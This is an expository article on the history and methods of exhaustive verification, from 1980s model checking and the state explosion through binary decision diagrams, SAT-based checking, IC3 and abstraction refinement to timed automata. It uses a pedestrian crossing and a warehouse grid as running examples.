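# How far exhaustive verification reaches as environments grow

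## The 1980s: checking every state of a small controller

Exhaustive verification means proving that a machine or program behaves correctly in every possible situation, whereas testing tries only some of them. The proof is about a model, a mathematical description of the system and its environment, so it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. A simple way to verify a small controller is to list every situation it can get into and check each one. Computer scientists worked out how to automate this in the early 1980s and called the method model checking. Chip makers now use it routinely.

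Checking every state is difficult because the list of states grows exponentially with the number of parts in the system. Researchers have worked on this problem for four decades, first for circuits and programs, and later for vehicles, neural networks and agents that act in environments their designers cannot list. The basic ideas are easiest to see in a very small system.

### A crossing with eight states

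A pedestrian crossing might have a light for cars, a light for pedestrians and a push button. Each light is green or red, and a button request is either pending or not. A *state* is a complete description of the system and its environment at one moment, so a state of the crossing consists of three yes-or-no facts. The *state space*, the set of all states the model allows, has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members.

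A *transition system* adds the steps that can lead from one state to the next. Suppose the crossing starts in state A, where cars have green, pedestrians have red and no request is pending. It can stay in A, or move to B if someone presses the button. B differs from A only in that a request is pending. From B it goes to C, where cars have red, pedestrians have green and no request is pending. From C it goes back to A. Pressing the button has no effect while pedestrians have green.

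A, B and C make up the *reachable set*, which is all the states the system can get into from its allowed starting states. The other five states, including the two where both lights are green, are part of the state space, but the system can never reach them.

A *specification* states precisely what the system must or must not do. "The two lights are never green together" is a *safety property*, meaning that something bad never happens. Any violation shows after finitely many steps, so a recording that ends with both lights green is enough to prove one. "Whoever presses the button eventually gets a green light" is a *liveness property*, meaning that something good eventually happens. No finite recording can refute it, since a pedestrian who has waited an hour may still get a green light in the next minute. In a system with finitely many states, a liveness violation is therefore a loop that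 the system can repeat forever without the good thing happening.

The crossing is small enough to find its reachable set exactly. In bigger systems that often takes too much computation, so engineers use an *over-approximation*, a set that contains every reachable state and perhaps others. If an engineer ignores the button and records only that the two lights always differ, four states fit the description. They include A, B and C but neither of the both-green states, so the crossing is safe. A cruder description, "at least one light is green", fits six states, including the two unsafe ones. This doesn't settle whether the crossing is safe, because an over-approximation may include unsafe states that the system can't reach, as it does here. A method is *sound* if it never leads to an unsafe system being declared safe. Declaring a system safe only when its over-approximation contains no unsafe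 states is sound. Declaring the crossing safe after watching it for an afternoon without an accident is not, because it might still reach an unsafe state later.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds the likelihood of each step. In an MDP, an agent chooses actions, and each action leads to next states with known probabilities. Suppose the crossing's controller can choose "switch" or "wait" in B, and the relay behind the lamps sticks once in a hundred attempts. "Switch" then leads from B to C with probability 0.99 and leaves the crossing in B with probability 0.01. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. Under the policy "always switch in B", the chance that a pedestrian is still waiting after three attempts is one in a million. The first model checkers did not use probabilities and represented only whether a step was possible.

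### Two pairs of inventors

Before 1981, verifying a program meant proving it correct by hand, from axioms about each kind of instruction. E. Allen Emerson, one of the inventors of model checking, recalled in an interview with Communications of the ACM that people wrote papers of about 15 pages to prove half a page of program correct.

In 1977, Amir Pnueli proposed that temporal logic, which philosophers had developed to study how arguments use time, suited programs that ideally run forever, such as operating systems. By the late 1970s, engineers of communication protocols had also begun to use computers to explore the joint states of sender and receiver. Gerard Holzmann's program *pan* did this at AT&T, and found its first real bug in telephone switching software on November 21, 1980, as Clarke recounts in *The Birth of Model Checking*. But the protocol engineers lacked a good language for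 liveness. They could easily describe a deadlock, but had trouble characterising an undesirable loop.

Edmund Clarke and Emerson, working in the United States, combined the two in a paper for a workshop in May 1981. Jean-Pierre Queille and Joseph Sifakis did the same in France, in a technical report dated June 1981. Both pairs kept the model of the program separate from the formula to check, computed the set of states in which the formula holds, and tried their method on the same protocol. Queille and Sifakis's logic had no "until" operator, and they did not analyse the running time of their algorithm.

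The idea was feasible because, in a program with several processes running at once, the part that controls which process runs next often does not depend on the data the processes exchange. An analyst can therefore leave out the data and keep a model with a finite number of states.

In *Model Checking*, their Turing Award lecture, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) recall that the method met mostly with confusion and disinterest, and that many people thought it could not work well in practice. A student programmed the first implementation, which handled liveness incorrectly. Clarke and Emerson discovered the error while demonstrating the program to the protocol researcher Gregor Bochmann. Even a sound method cannot guarantee correct results if the program that implements it has a bug.

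### Labelling the state graph

Clarke and Emerson wrote specifications in computation tree logic (CTL), which treats the possible futures from any state as a branching tree. Each CTL operator combines A ("along every path") or E ("along some path") with F ("eventually"), G ("always"), X ("in the next state") or U ("until"). For example, AF *walk* means that a green light for pedestrians is inevitable, EF *walk* means that it is possible, and AG *p* means that *p* holds in every state the system can reach from the current state. The liveness requirement for the crossing becomes AG(*request* → AF *walk*), which means that in every reachable state, a pending request makes a green light inevitable.

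The algorithm breaks this formula into pieces and works from the smallest to the largest. At each stage it labels every state with the pieces that are true there. On the graph of A, B and C it goes as follows.

1. It labels the basic facts. B gets *request*, and C gets *walk*.
2. It turns to AF *walk*. C gets the label at once, because pedestrians have green there already. B gets it next, because its only successor, C, has it. A does not, because A can follow itself forever if nobody presses the button.
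3. It combines these labels into *request* → AF *walk*. The implication holds in A and C, where no request is pending, and in B, where AF *walk* is true.
4. It checks AG by looking for a path to any state that lacks the label from stage 3. There is none, so all three states get the whole formula, and the crossing meets its specification.

The 1981 version handled stage 2 by sweeping over the whole graph repeatedly until no label changed. Each sweep might add only one state, so the running time grew with the square of the size of the graph. *Automatic Verification of Finite-State Concurrent Systems Using Temporal Logic Specifications* (Clarke, Emerson and Sistla, 1986) replaced the sweeps with a depth-first search, which follows one path as far as it goes before backing up. It searches onward from each state at most once. At a state where *walk* is false, the search visits the successors in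 turn. If it reaches a state already on its current path, it has found a loop on which *walk* never happens, and AF *walk* is false. If every successor satisfies the formula, so does the state. For formulas about *some* path, the algorithm starts from the states where the goal holds and works backwards along the arrows.

The total cost is proportional to

length of the formula × (number of states + number of transitions),

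where the length counts every operator and operand. A formula of length 10 on a graph with 1,000 states and 5,000 transitions takes on the order of 60,000 elementary steps. The price of this economy is a restricted language. If a single A or E may govern an arbitrary combination of time operators, the problem becomes PSPACE-complete, a class for which computer scientists expect no efficient algorithm.

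When a check fails, the checker can also print a *counterexample*, a path that shows how the property is violated. If the controller at the crossing may prolong the green light for cars, there is an additional arrow from B back to B. B then loses its label in stage 2, since one of its successors is B itself. Stage 3 fails in B, stage 4 finds the path from A to B, and the checker can print a counterexample that starts in A, goes to B and stays there forever. For a safety property, a counterexample is a path from a starting state to a bad one, while for a liveness property it is a path that runs into a loop. Michael Browne, of Clarke's group, added the feature to a checker in 1984, and the Turing lecture by Clarke and colleagues notes that some people use model checking only for its counterexamples.

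### A traffic controller with 344 states

*Automatic Verification of Sequential Circuits Using Temporal Logic* (Browne, Clarke and colleagues, 1986) works through a controller for a junction where a one-way eastbound road crosses a two-way north-south road. Three sensors (N, S and E) detect cars, and three signals (N-Go, S-Go and E-Go) let them through. The safety property is that E-Go is never on at the same time as N-Go or S-Go. The liveness properties require that every waiting car eventually gets its signal. Another formula, EF(N-Go ∧ S-Go), requires that north and south traffic can sometimes cross together, which rules out a design that stays safe by letting very few cars through.

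The first design used two locks, one for each road. It compiled into a machine with 43 states, or 344 when combined with the eight possible combinations of sensor readings. The checker confirmed that collisions were impossible but found that a car from the north might wait forever. In its counterexample, cars from the north and south left the junction simultaneously. The code for each direction released the lock only if the other direction's signal was off. Both signals were still on, so neither released it. The car from the east then waited for that lock while holding its own, and everything stopped. Changing two lines fixed the fault, and the repaired controller, with 248 states, passed every check.

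A person reading the design could have found this bug, but readers tend to miss bugs of this kind. *A traffic light controller*, a page from a tutorial for the later model checker SMV, describes a second fault in a similar design. If the southern light goes off at the same moment the northern one goes on, the controller clears the lock, and the eastern light can turn green while other traffic is moving through the intersection.

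Both versions pass only on the assumption that no car sits at a green light forever. Without it, one parked car would falsify every liveness property. Clarke and his collaborators added support for such *fairness constraints* to the checker, which then considers only paths on which the stated condition holds infinitely often. They also needed fairness constraints for the alternating-bit protocol, a scheme for sending messages over an unreliable line. In the 251-state version they checked in 1986, all three requirements failed at first because the model allowed the line to lose every message, and held once the checker ignored such paths. The constraints are assumptions about the environment that the checker does not verify. According to the SMV tutorial, if any of them is false, everything proved with their help is invalid.

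The method also caught faults in other people's designs. Browne and colleagues checked a 152-state queue circuit from a well-known textbook on chip design and found that it could issue two output requests in response to one input. Adding two inverters removed the fault. They still declined to call the repaired circuit correct, because their list of properties was incomplete and their model gave every gate the same delay.

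### Carts on a grid

In principle the method applies very widely, since finite-state models cover every digital circuit and every software system on a digital computer (IEEE Spectrum, 1996). Its running time is linear in the size of the state graph, but engineers describe a system by its components, and each new component multiplies the number of states. An n-bit counter has 2ⁿ states, and n processes with m states each can have mⁿ states together. This growth is called the *state explosion*. Clarke and colleagues say in their Turing lecture that no algorithm can avoid it in the worst case, assuming that the complexity classes P and PSPACE differ.

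Consider a robot in a warehouse, on a floor of 10 by 10 squares, with k carts moving about. Each of the k + 1 movers can be on any of 100 squares, so there are up to 100ᵏ⁺¹ joint positions. Clarke's group had a checker called EMC that handled graphs of 10⁴ to 10⁵ states at about 100 states a second, by Clarke's account. At that speed the warehouse would take this long:

| Carts | Joint positions | Time at 100 states a second |
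|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 second |
| 1 | 10⁴ | under 2 minutes |
| 2 | 10⁶ | about 3 hours |
| 3 | 10⁸ | 12 days |
| 4 | 10¹⁰ | 3 years |
| 9 | 10²⁰ | 32 billion years |

A computer a million times faster would still need about 32,000 years for nine carts, and storing one bit for each of the 10²⁰ states would take 12.5 million terabytes. Excluding positions in which two movers share a square only reduces the count for three carts from 100 million to 94 million. If the nine carts are interchangeable, a checker can treat arrangements that differ only in which cart is which as one. This reduces the count much more, but about 4 × 10¹⁴ states remain. Adding detail increases the count. With one of four headings recorded for each mover, even three carts produce 2.6 × 10¹⁰ states. The number of transitions also grows. If all four movers can act at once, each stepping in one of four directions or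 staying put, a state can have up to 5⁴ = 625 successors.

A system with three carts is about the largest that could be checked at the time. In *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992), Burch, Clarke and colleagues surveyed the methods that store states one by one and put their limit at 10⁸ reachable states. That was the highest figure anyone had reported, and the systems checked in ordinary practice were much smaller. The demonstration example in 1983 was a version of the alternating-bit protocol with 20 states, according to *Model Checking and Abstraction* (1994). In 1986 the technique's inventors recommended it for systems with no more than a few thousand states.

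Browne and colleagues wrote in 1986 that the methods were probably not practical for large circuits, because of the size of the state graphs. They hoped instead to verify small subcircuits in detail and then use simplified models of them as parts of larger circuits. Their forecast was about right for checkers that list states individually. It was wrong for circuits because other researchers found ways to avoid listing the states, chiefly by using binary decision diagrams, a compact way to represent logical formulas, each of which can describe an enormous set of states.

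### SPIN: fewer orders, fewer bits

Holzmann kept using explicit search and extended it to larger systems. His checker SPIN, whose first full version dates from 1989, is for software in which several processes run side by side without a common clock, such as communication protocols. It builds the graph *on the fly*, generating states as the search needs them, so it can stop at the first error without constructing the rest.

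Much of the explosion in such software comes from the order of events. Suppose ten carts in ten separate rooms each take one step. There are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, which together pass through 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different states. If no cart affects another, all these orders end in the same state. *Partial-order reduction* uses this to check fewer states. Two actions are independent if doing them in either order gives the same state. When a set of actions is independent of everything else that could happen, and the specification does not depend on their order, the checker follows only one order. For the ten carts, it visits 11 states.

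How much these methods save depends on the system. Burch and colleagues objected that they address only one source of the state explosion and do nothing for synchronous machines. All parts of such a machine move on the same tick, so there are no orders to choose between, and a great deal of hardware works this way. The methods also suit the shared warehouse floor poorly, because a specification that forbids collisions depends on where every mover is at every moment, which leaves far fewer steps whose order doesn't matter.

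*Bit-state hashing* saves memory instead. A search has to remember which states it has visited, or it would keep exploring the same ones. At 100 bytes per state, 10⁸ states take 10 gigabytes, far more memory than a typical computer had in 1990. With hashing, the checker replaces the stored states with a long row of bits, all zero at first. A hash function maps each new state to a position in that row, and the checker sets the bit there to one. If the bit is already one, the checker assumes that it has seen the state before and backtracks. *On the Verification of Temporal Properties* (Godefroid and Holzmann, 1993) presents a search algorithm for temporal properties that was designed to be compatible with bit-state hashing.

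The assumption is sometimes wrong, because two different states can hash to the same bit. The search then skips the second state, along with any states it could reach only from there. With 10⁸ states and one gigabyte of bits, this happens roughly 600,000 times. Adding a second, independent hash function, and counting a state as seen only if both its bits are set, reduces that to about 20,000. Any error the search finds is genuine, since the checker reached it by real steps of the model. But if the search finds none, the system may still be unsafe. Bit-state hashing is therefore not sound, and a search that uses it is closer to extremely thorough testing than to proof. It can still be a sensible choice for a protocol with too many states to store in full, provided nobody reports the result as a verification.

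### Explicit search today

Engineers still list states one by one, mostly to check designs before anyone writes the code. A common tool is TLC, the explicit-state checker for TLA+, a specification language by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. It suits, for instance, protocols that keep copies of data consistent across several servers, where messages, failures and recoveries can interleave in more ways than a tester would think to try. Each check covers a small, fixed configuration, such as three servers and a few messages. TLC does not prove that a fourth server would bring no new kind of error, so engineers have to judge that themselves.

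Some checkers work on finished code instead. Clarke told Communications of the ACM that Java Pathfinder, developed at NASA Ames, simulates the compiled form of a Java program to find errors. Listing states without any reduction has a modest reach. In their 2009 Turing lecture, Clarke and colleagues judged that it may be adequate for systems with 10⁶ states. That many states is enough to cover the robot and two carts on the warehouse floor.

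## The 1990s: formulas that stand for huge sets of states

A formula can cover far more states than the 10⁸ or so that checkers could list one by one, because its length does not depend on how many states satisfy it. The formula "the light for cars is green" is true in half of the states, whether the system has eight states or 10²⁹. In the late 1980s, several research groups began searching for reachable states by computing with formulas instead of individual states, a method known as symbolic model checking.

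### The crossing as a formula

Three yes-or-no variables describe the pedestrian crossing: *c* is true when cars have green, *w* when pedestrians have green ("walk") and *r* when a request is pending. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The starting state A is *c* ∧ ¬*w* ∧ ¬*r*. Dropping ¬*r* leaves *c* ∧ ¬*w*, which holds in both A and B, so the shorter formula stands for the larger set.

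A formula can also describe the steps. It needs a second copy of the variables, *c′*, *w′* and *r′*, for the values after the step. The transition formula T joins these three lines with "or":

- A to A or B: *c* ∧ ¬*w* ∧ ¬*r* ∧ *c′* ∧ ¬*w′*
- B to C: *c* ∧ ¬*w* ∧ *r* ∧ ¬*c′* ∧ *w′* ∧ ¬*r′*
- C to A: ¬*c* ∧ *w* ∧ ¬*r* ∧ *c′* ∧ ¬*w′* ∧ ¬*r′*

The first line doesn't mention *r′*, because someone may or may not press the button. The five unreachable states have no steps, which keeps the example short.

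To find all successors of a set Z, the checker forms Z ∧ T, eliminates the unprimed variables and then removes the primes. Eliminating a variable *v* from a formula *f* means replacing *f* with *f*(*v* = 0) ∨ *f*(*v* = 1), which is true whenever some value of *v* makes *f* true. From A, the search goes like this:

1. Z₀ is *c* ∧ ¬*w* ∧ ¬*r*. Only the first line of T is compatible with it, and elimination leaves *c′* ∧ ¬*w′*. Adding these successors to Z₀ gives Z₁ = *c* ∧ ¬*w*, which is A and B.
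2. The first two lines of T are compatible with Z₁. Adding the new successors gives Z₂ = (*c* ∧ ¬*w*) ∨ (¬*c* ∧ *w* ∧ ¬*r*), which is A, B and C.
3. The third line now applies too, but it only leads back to A. Z₃ equals Z₂, and the search stops.

Another round leaves Z₂ unchanged, which makes it a *fixed point*, and this fixed point is the set of reachable states. No state satisfies Z₂ ∧ *c* ∧ *w*, and no step leads out of Z₂, so the two lights are never green together, however long the system runs.

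Each round handles every state in the current set at once. With *n* variables the search could need up to 2ⁿ rounds, but Kenneth McMillan notes in the thesis *Symbolic Model Checking* (1992) that the number is often quite small in practice. The search can also run backwards from the bad states to their predecessors, and then test whether the result includes any starting state. Liveness checks work in a similar way. To find the states from which a pedestrian might wait forever, the checker starts with all states in which pedestrians have red and repeatedly removes those with no successor left in the set.

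### Binary decision diagrams

The search needs a compact way to store formulas and a fast way to tell whether two of them mean the same thing. Randal Bryant supplied both in 1986 with the (ordered) binary decision diagram. It starts from a tree of questions that asks for the value of each variable in a fixed order and ends in "true" or "false". For Z₂ the full tree has seven questions and eight endings. Two rules shrink it: merge any identical subtrees, and delete any question whose two answers lead to the same place. Four questions remain:

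1. Is *c* true? If yes, go to 2. If no, go to 3.
2. Is *w* true? If yes, the ending is "false". If no, it is "true".
3. Is *w* true? If yes, go to 4. If no, the ending is "false".
4. Is *r* true? If yes, the ending is "false". If no, it is "true".

Bryant proved that, once the order of the variables is fixed, every Boolean function has exactly one such diagram, so the checker can recognise a fixed point with a single comparison. Joining two diagrams with "and" or "or" takes at most about as many steps as the product of their sizes. Eliminating a long list of variables can take many more. McMillan's thesis includes a proof that if such elimination were always possible in polynomial time, P would equal NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

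The order of the variables can greatly affect a diagram's size. Suppose a diagram checks whether two 12-bit numbers are equal. If it tests the first bit of each number, then the second bit of each, and so on, it needs three tests per pair of bits, or 36 in all. If it tests every bit of one number before starting on the other, it needs a separate branch for each of the 4,096 values the first number could have, and contains 12,285 tests.

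### A pipeline with 10²⁹ states

Burch and colleagues tried the method on a three-stage pipeline, a circuit that works on several instructions at once, each at a different stage. It read two operands from a file of four registers, combined them in an arithmetic unit and wrote the result back to a register. A bypass let the next instruction use a result before the circuit wrote it back, and a stall signal marked clock cycles without an instruction.

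The simplest version had a single instruction, exclusive-or, which sets each bit of the result to 1 if the corresponding bits of the operands differ. Its specification was that, unless there is a stall, the destination register three cycles from now holds the exclusive-or of the values in the two source registers two cycles from now. The two-cycle delay gives earlier instructions time to write their results. A second formula required all other registers to stay unchanged.

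The group varied the length of the registers from 1 to 12 bits and built versions that could do exclusive-or, addition or both. At 12 bits the pipeline has about 1.5 × 10²⁹ reachable states. Clarke's earlier checker, at 100 states a second, would have needed around 5 × 10¹⁹ years to list them. For the 8-bit exclusive-or version, the diagram for the transition formula had 42,000 nodes (questions), and the check took about 22 minutes on a Sun 3/60 workstation. As the registers got longer, the number of states grew exponentially, but the transition diagram grew only linearly and the running time polynomially. Including an exclusive-or instruction in the addition pipeline roughly doubled the number of nodes.

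This was possible because the circuit repeats the same structure for every bit. The group ordered the variables so that those for each bit position were together. Exclusive-or treats each position separately, and addition passes only a carry from one position to the next. A fixed number of signals therefore connects each position's variables to the next position's, and every extra bit adds a block of about the same size to the diagram.

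Bryant proved in 1991 that no variable order keeps the decision diagram for multiplication small. The middle bit of a product depends on every bit of both factors, and the information that has to pass from one part of the diagram to the next grows with the length of the numbers. Burch and colleagues expected that adding a multiply instruction to their pipeline would quickly make the diagram unmanageable.

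### Why the number of states says little about difficulty

In *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs*, Biere, Cimatti and colleagues (1999) checked a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers, one output bit at a time. McMillan's checker SMV, which uses decision diagrams, took 15 minutes for the lowest bit and 12 hours for the seventh, and had not finished the eighth after 17 hours. A newer version of SMV ran out of memory, at one gigabyte, on the ninth. Two 16-bit numbers form only about 4.3 billion pairs, so the multiplier should have been far easier to check than the pipeline if difficulty depended only on the number of states.

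The size of a diagram can depend heavily on how the states are described. In the warehouse from the previous section, suppose ten carts stand on different squares of the 10 by 10 floor. If the diagram reads the carts' positions one at a time, then after five carts it needs a separate node for every set of squares they might occupy, and there are 75 million such sets. But if the carts are interchangeable, the diagram can use one variable per square to record whether a cart is on it. It then only has to track how many carts have been counted so far, up to ten, so 1,000 nodes describe all 17 trillion arrangements.

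The direction of the search also matters. McMillan checked an arbiter, a circuit that decides which of several devices may use a shared line. The arbiter passes a token around a ring of cells, one per device, so that no device waits forever. At first, the time for one liveness check doubled with every added cell, because the backward search also covered states with several tokens, which can never occur. Once the checker computed the reachable states first and ignored the rest, the total running time grew only with the square of the number of cells.

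Chan, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Optimizing Symbolic Model Checking for Statecharts*, found the opposite for two aircraft systems, one for avoiding collisions and one for distributing electrical power. Forward searches were much less efficient than backward ones. Adding a counter to the model made the checks substantially faster, even though it increased the number of variables, reachable states and search rounds. They judged that the size of the diagrams had replaced the number of reachable states as the limit.

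### The worst case

No notation can make every set of states short to write down. A system with *n* yes-or-no variables has 2ⁿ states, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible sets of states. Because there are only 2ᵐ different texts of *m* bits, most sets need a description about as long as a table with one bit for every state. Symbolic methods work when a circuit's sets of states are much more regular than randomly chosen ones.

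A short description doesn't guarantee a quick answer either. Model checking is PSPACE-complete for systems described by formulas, and McMillan sketches why. For any machine that uses a limited amount of memory, a modest number of Boolean variables can record its memory contents and internal state, and a short formula can describe each step. Whether the machine accepts its input then depends on which states this system can reach. A checker that answered all such questions quickly could solve every problem in PSPACE quickly, which computer scientists consider very unlikely.

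The linear running time of the 1986 algorithm doesn't contradict this, since the state graph can be exponentially larger than the formulas that describe it. Memory is less of a problem in theory, since a polynomial amount is always enough, but a method that saves memory in this way may take exponential time in the worst case.

### Bounded model checking

By the end of the 1990s, checkers based on decision diagrams could usually handle designs with hundreds of state variables, but not larger ones. Biere and colleagues turned to *satisfiability solvers*, programs that look for values that make a Boolean formula true. These solvers do not build a diagram of all solutions, and they could already handle thousands of variables.

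Bounded model checking asks a solver whether an error can occur within *k* steps. The checker makes *k* + 1 copies of the state variables, s₀ to sₖ, and builds the formula

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ bad(sₖ)),

where I describes the starting states. Any solution is a counterexample, written out state by state. If there is none, the checker increases *k* and tries again, so the first counterexample it finds is as short as possible.

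For liveness, the formula also requires a step from the last state back to an earlier one, because a liveness error is a loop. In an example from the 1999 paper, a three-bit register should be empty after three shifts, but a mistake feeds in a 1 each time instead of a 0. With *k* = 2, the solver finds a case where the register is full of ones and stays that way forever.

If the solver finds no violation, the system is safe for *k* steps but may still fail at step *k* + 1. Consider a 64-bit counter that starts at 0, goes up by 2 at each step and returns to 0 after the largest even number. The specification is that it never equals 5. This holds because the counter is always even, but checking 1,000 steps proves it only for those steps.

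To get a proof for all time, *k* has to reach the *diameter* of the state graph, which is the most steps ever needed to get from one state to another that it can reach. For the counter, the diameter is about 9 × 10¹⁸. Computing the diameter is hard. A solver can more easily find the length of the longest path that never repeats a state, which is also a safe bound but may be much too high. For example, if every state leads directly to every other, the diameter is 1, but the longest path without repetition visits every state.

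Sometimes the bound is small enough to complete a proof. For a circuit that rotates the contents of a set of registers, Biere and colleagues showed that the bound equals the number of registers, and they completed the proof for ten registers in about a minute. The decision-diagram checker ran out of memory at seven. For a circuit that shares a resource among several users, they had no usable bound and could only rule out counterexamples of length 5 and 10. When they introduced a fault into that circuit, the solver found it almost instantly.

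Industry adopted the method largely to find bugs. *Bounded Model Checking* (Cimatti, 2003) describes it as complementing decision diagrams and says it can find many errors in systems too complex for competing techniques. The method received the Computer Aided Verification Award in 2018, and the citation, reproduced in course slides from TU Graz (2024), credits it with making model checkers a standard tool for hardware verification.

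### IC3: proof by induction

Bradley (2011), in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling*, used the same solvers to prove by induction that a system stays safe, however many steps it takes. If a set of states contains every starting state and no bad state, and no step leads out of it, the system can never reach a bad state.

The specification alone rarely describes such a set. "The counter is not 5" holds at the start, but 3 also satisfies it, and a step from 3 leads to 5. Bradley's algorithm, IC3, therefore tries to show that the counter cannot reach 3. Excluding only 3 takes a long clause, "the last bit is 0, or the second-to-last bit is 0, or one of the other bits is 1", which IC3 tries to shorten. Here it can keep just "the last bit is 0", which is true at the start and stays true because adding 2 never changes the last bit. This shorter clause excludes all 2⁶³ odd numbers and completes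 the proof.

Most systems need many clauses, some of which hold only for a limited time. IC3 therefore keeps a sequence of sets F₀, F₁, …, Fₖ. F₀ contains just the starting states, and each Fᵢ is an over-approximation of the states the system can reach in at most *i* steps. None of them contains a bad state, and every step from one set leads into the next. The algorithm then repeats the following:

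1. It asks the solver whether any state in Fₖ can reach a bad state in one step.
2. If there is such a state, IC3 looks for a clause that excludes it. A predecessor may stand in the way, in which case IC3 deals with the predecessor first. If the chain of predecessors leads back to a starting state, it has found a real counterexample.
3. If there is no such state, it adds a new set to the sequence and carries forward every clause that still holds one step later.
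4. If two neighbouring sets become equal, no step leads out of them, and the system is safe for all time.

IC3 sends the solver a great many small queries, each involving a single step of the system, whereas bounded model checking copies the transition formula for every step. IC3 therefore needs relatively little memory. In *Understanding IC3*, Bradley acknowledges that it is often slower than bounded model checking at finding bugs, but reports that in industrial use it has found deep bugs that other formal techniques could not. In principle, IC3 always terminates on a finite system, but not necessarily in a reasonable time.

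### Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement

Another way to get a proof for all time is to leave out most of the system. Engineers had long done this by hand, which, according to Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2003), in *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*, took considerable creativity and insight. The same group had automated it three years earlier. Their method is a loop of four stages, and it can be followed on the 64-bit counter:

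1. **Abstract.** Group the states by a few facts. Here the only fact is whether the counter equals 5, so there are two groups. One group can lead to another if any state in the first has a step to any state in the second.
2. **Check.** The abstract system is an over-approximation, because every real step has a counterpart in it. If it is safe, the real system is safe for all time. Here it isn't, since "not 5" can lead to "5" by way of the step from 3 to 5.
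3. **Test the counterexample.** Follow the same path in the real system. The counter starts at 0 and its next value is 2, so this counterexample is spurious. Had the path been possible, the checker would have reported a genuine error.
4. **Refine.** Add a fact that separates 0, where the real system was, from 3, which caused the false alarm. The last bit does this. Return to stage 2, where even numbers now lead only to even numbers, and the proof is complete with three groups instead of 1.8 × 10¹⁹ states.

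A poor choice in stage 4 can ruin the method. If the new fact is "the counter equals 3", the next spurious counterexample goes through a different odd number, and so on through all 2⁶³ of them. Much of *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) is therefore about analysing spurious counterexamples and keeping the abstract state space small. The conference paper includes an experiment on a Fujitsu design with about 500 one-bit latches, described in 10,000 lines of code.

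### Processors after the Pentium error

In 1994, users of Intel's Pentium processor found that it gave slightly wrong answers to certain divisions. The divider looked up digits of the result in a table, and some entries were missing. Intel took a charge of $475 million, mainly to replace the chips. Decision diagrams would have failed on the whole divider for the same reason they fail on a multiplier. But Bryant later showed that they can handle a single stage, and that checking this stage would have exposed the faulty entries.

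Chip makers expanded their use of formal verification in the following years, particularly for arithmetic. For the Core i7, released in 2008, Intel's engineers used proof as the main way to validate the execution units and dropped the usual coverage-driven testing for them. The verification took about 20 person-years. The engineers did a great deal of work to break the problem up, and they did not search the state space of the whole chip.

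Outside arithmetic, the method was often most useful where errors depended on rare sequences of events. McMillan checked the protocol that keeps copies of data consistent in a commercial Encore multiprocessor and found subtle errors that random simulation would have been very unlikely to find. Chan and colleagues found faults in a model of a Boeing power distribution system after simulation had left them reasonably confident in it. They say they aimed to find bugs, not to verify correctness.

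### The 2025 competition

The Hardware Model Checking Competition shows fairly well what current checkers can do. The 2025 organisers (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025*) allowed one hour, 16 processor cores and 120 gigabytes of memory per task. They started with 20,532 problems for the safety tracks and removed those that every entrant could solve within ten seconds, so the shares below understate how well the checkers would do on an ordinary mix of problems.

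| Track | Tasks | Best checker | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, circuits described bit by bit | 330 | rIC3 | 274 (83%) |
| Liveness, circuits described bit by bit | 264 | nuXmv | 220 (83%) |
| Safety, circuits described in words of several bits | 330 | rIC3 | 267 (81%) |
| Safety, words and memory arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 (53%) |

rIC3, which builds on Bradley's algorithm, proved 175 of the 330 bit-level safety tasks safe and found counterexamples in 99.

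Checkers still have bugs. HWMCC (2024) noted that a checker called SuperCAR had been inconsistent about whether some systems were safe. The organisers now accept a claim of safety in the bit-level safety track only with a certificate that a separate program can check. In 2025, 9 of the 992 certificates from the bit-level tracks were wrong, as were 23 of the 833 counterexamples. Checking them all took 33 hours, compared with 900 hours for solving the tasks. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (2025) likewise found that certificates add only a fraction to the total verification time, so there is little reason to omit them.

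Between them, the entrants left 86 of the 594 bit-level tasks and 171 of the 640 word-level tasks unsolved within the limits. Circuits with memory arrays were the hardest group. A memory with 32-bit addresses and 32-bit words holds about 137 billion bits, too many to give each its own variable, so a checker has to reason about the memory as a whole.

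## The 1990s: machines that move continuously

A digital circuit has finitely many states, even if there are too many to list, but a cart rolling across a warehouse floor has infinitely many because its position is a pair of real numbers. Dividing the floor into 100 squares gives a finite number of positions but discards where the cart is within its square. Two carts in neighbouring squares may be a metre apart or touching, and a checker that uses only the squares can't distinguish these cases.

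Engineers usually test such machines by simulation, which follows one starting state at a time and can miss rare failures. Chen and Sankaranarayanan, in *Reachability Analysis for Cyber-Physical Systems*, mention realistic systems in which nearly 100 million random simulations exposed no safety violation, although a more exhaustive analysis found one quite easily. In the early 1990s, computer scientists and control engineers began to extend model checking to these machines. To do this, they needed finite descriptions of infinite sets of states.

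### Timed automata

Time is the easiest continuous quantity to handle, because it always advances at the same rate. A *timed automaton* is a finite transition system with clocks added. A step can reset a clock to zero or require a clock to be above or below a whole number, or both. Suppose the controller at the pedestrian crossing may stop the cars only when they have had green for at least two minutes (clock *x*) and the request is at least one minute old (clock *y*). The clocks can take infinitely many pairs of values, but most differences between these pairs don't affect what happens next.

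In 1994, Alur and Dill, in *A theory of timed automata*, grouped these values into finitely many *regions*. Two pairs of clock values belong to the same region if they agree on three points:

1. Each clock has the same whole-number part in both, or is past the largest number that any step compares it with.
2. The fractional parts of the clocks are in the same order. Clocks past their largest number don't count.
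3. The same clocks show exact whole numbers, with the same exception.

For example, *x* = 0.3, *y* = 0.7 is in the same region as *x* = 0.1, *y* = 0.2, because in both cases *y* will reach 1 before *x* does. The pair *x* = 0.7, *y* = 0.3 is in a different region because *x* will reach 1 first. Any two pairs in one region allow the same steps now and pass through the same regions later. A checker can therefore replace the exact clock values with their region and use the algorithms for finite systems. The two clocks at the crossing have 28 regions: 6 single points, 14 line segments and 8 open areas.

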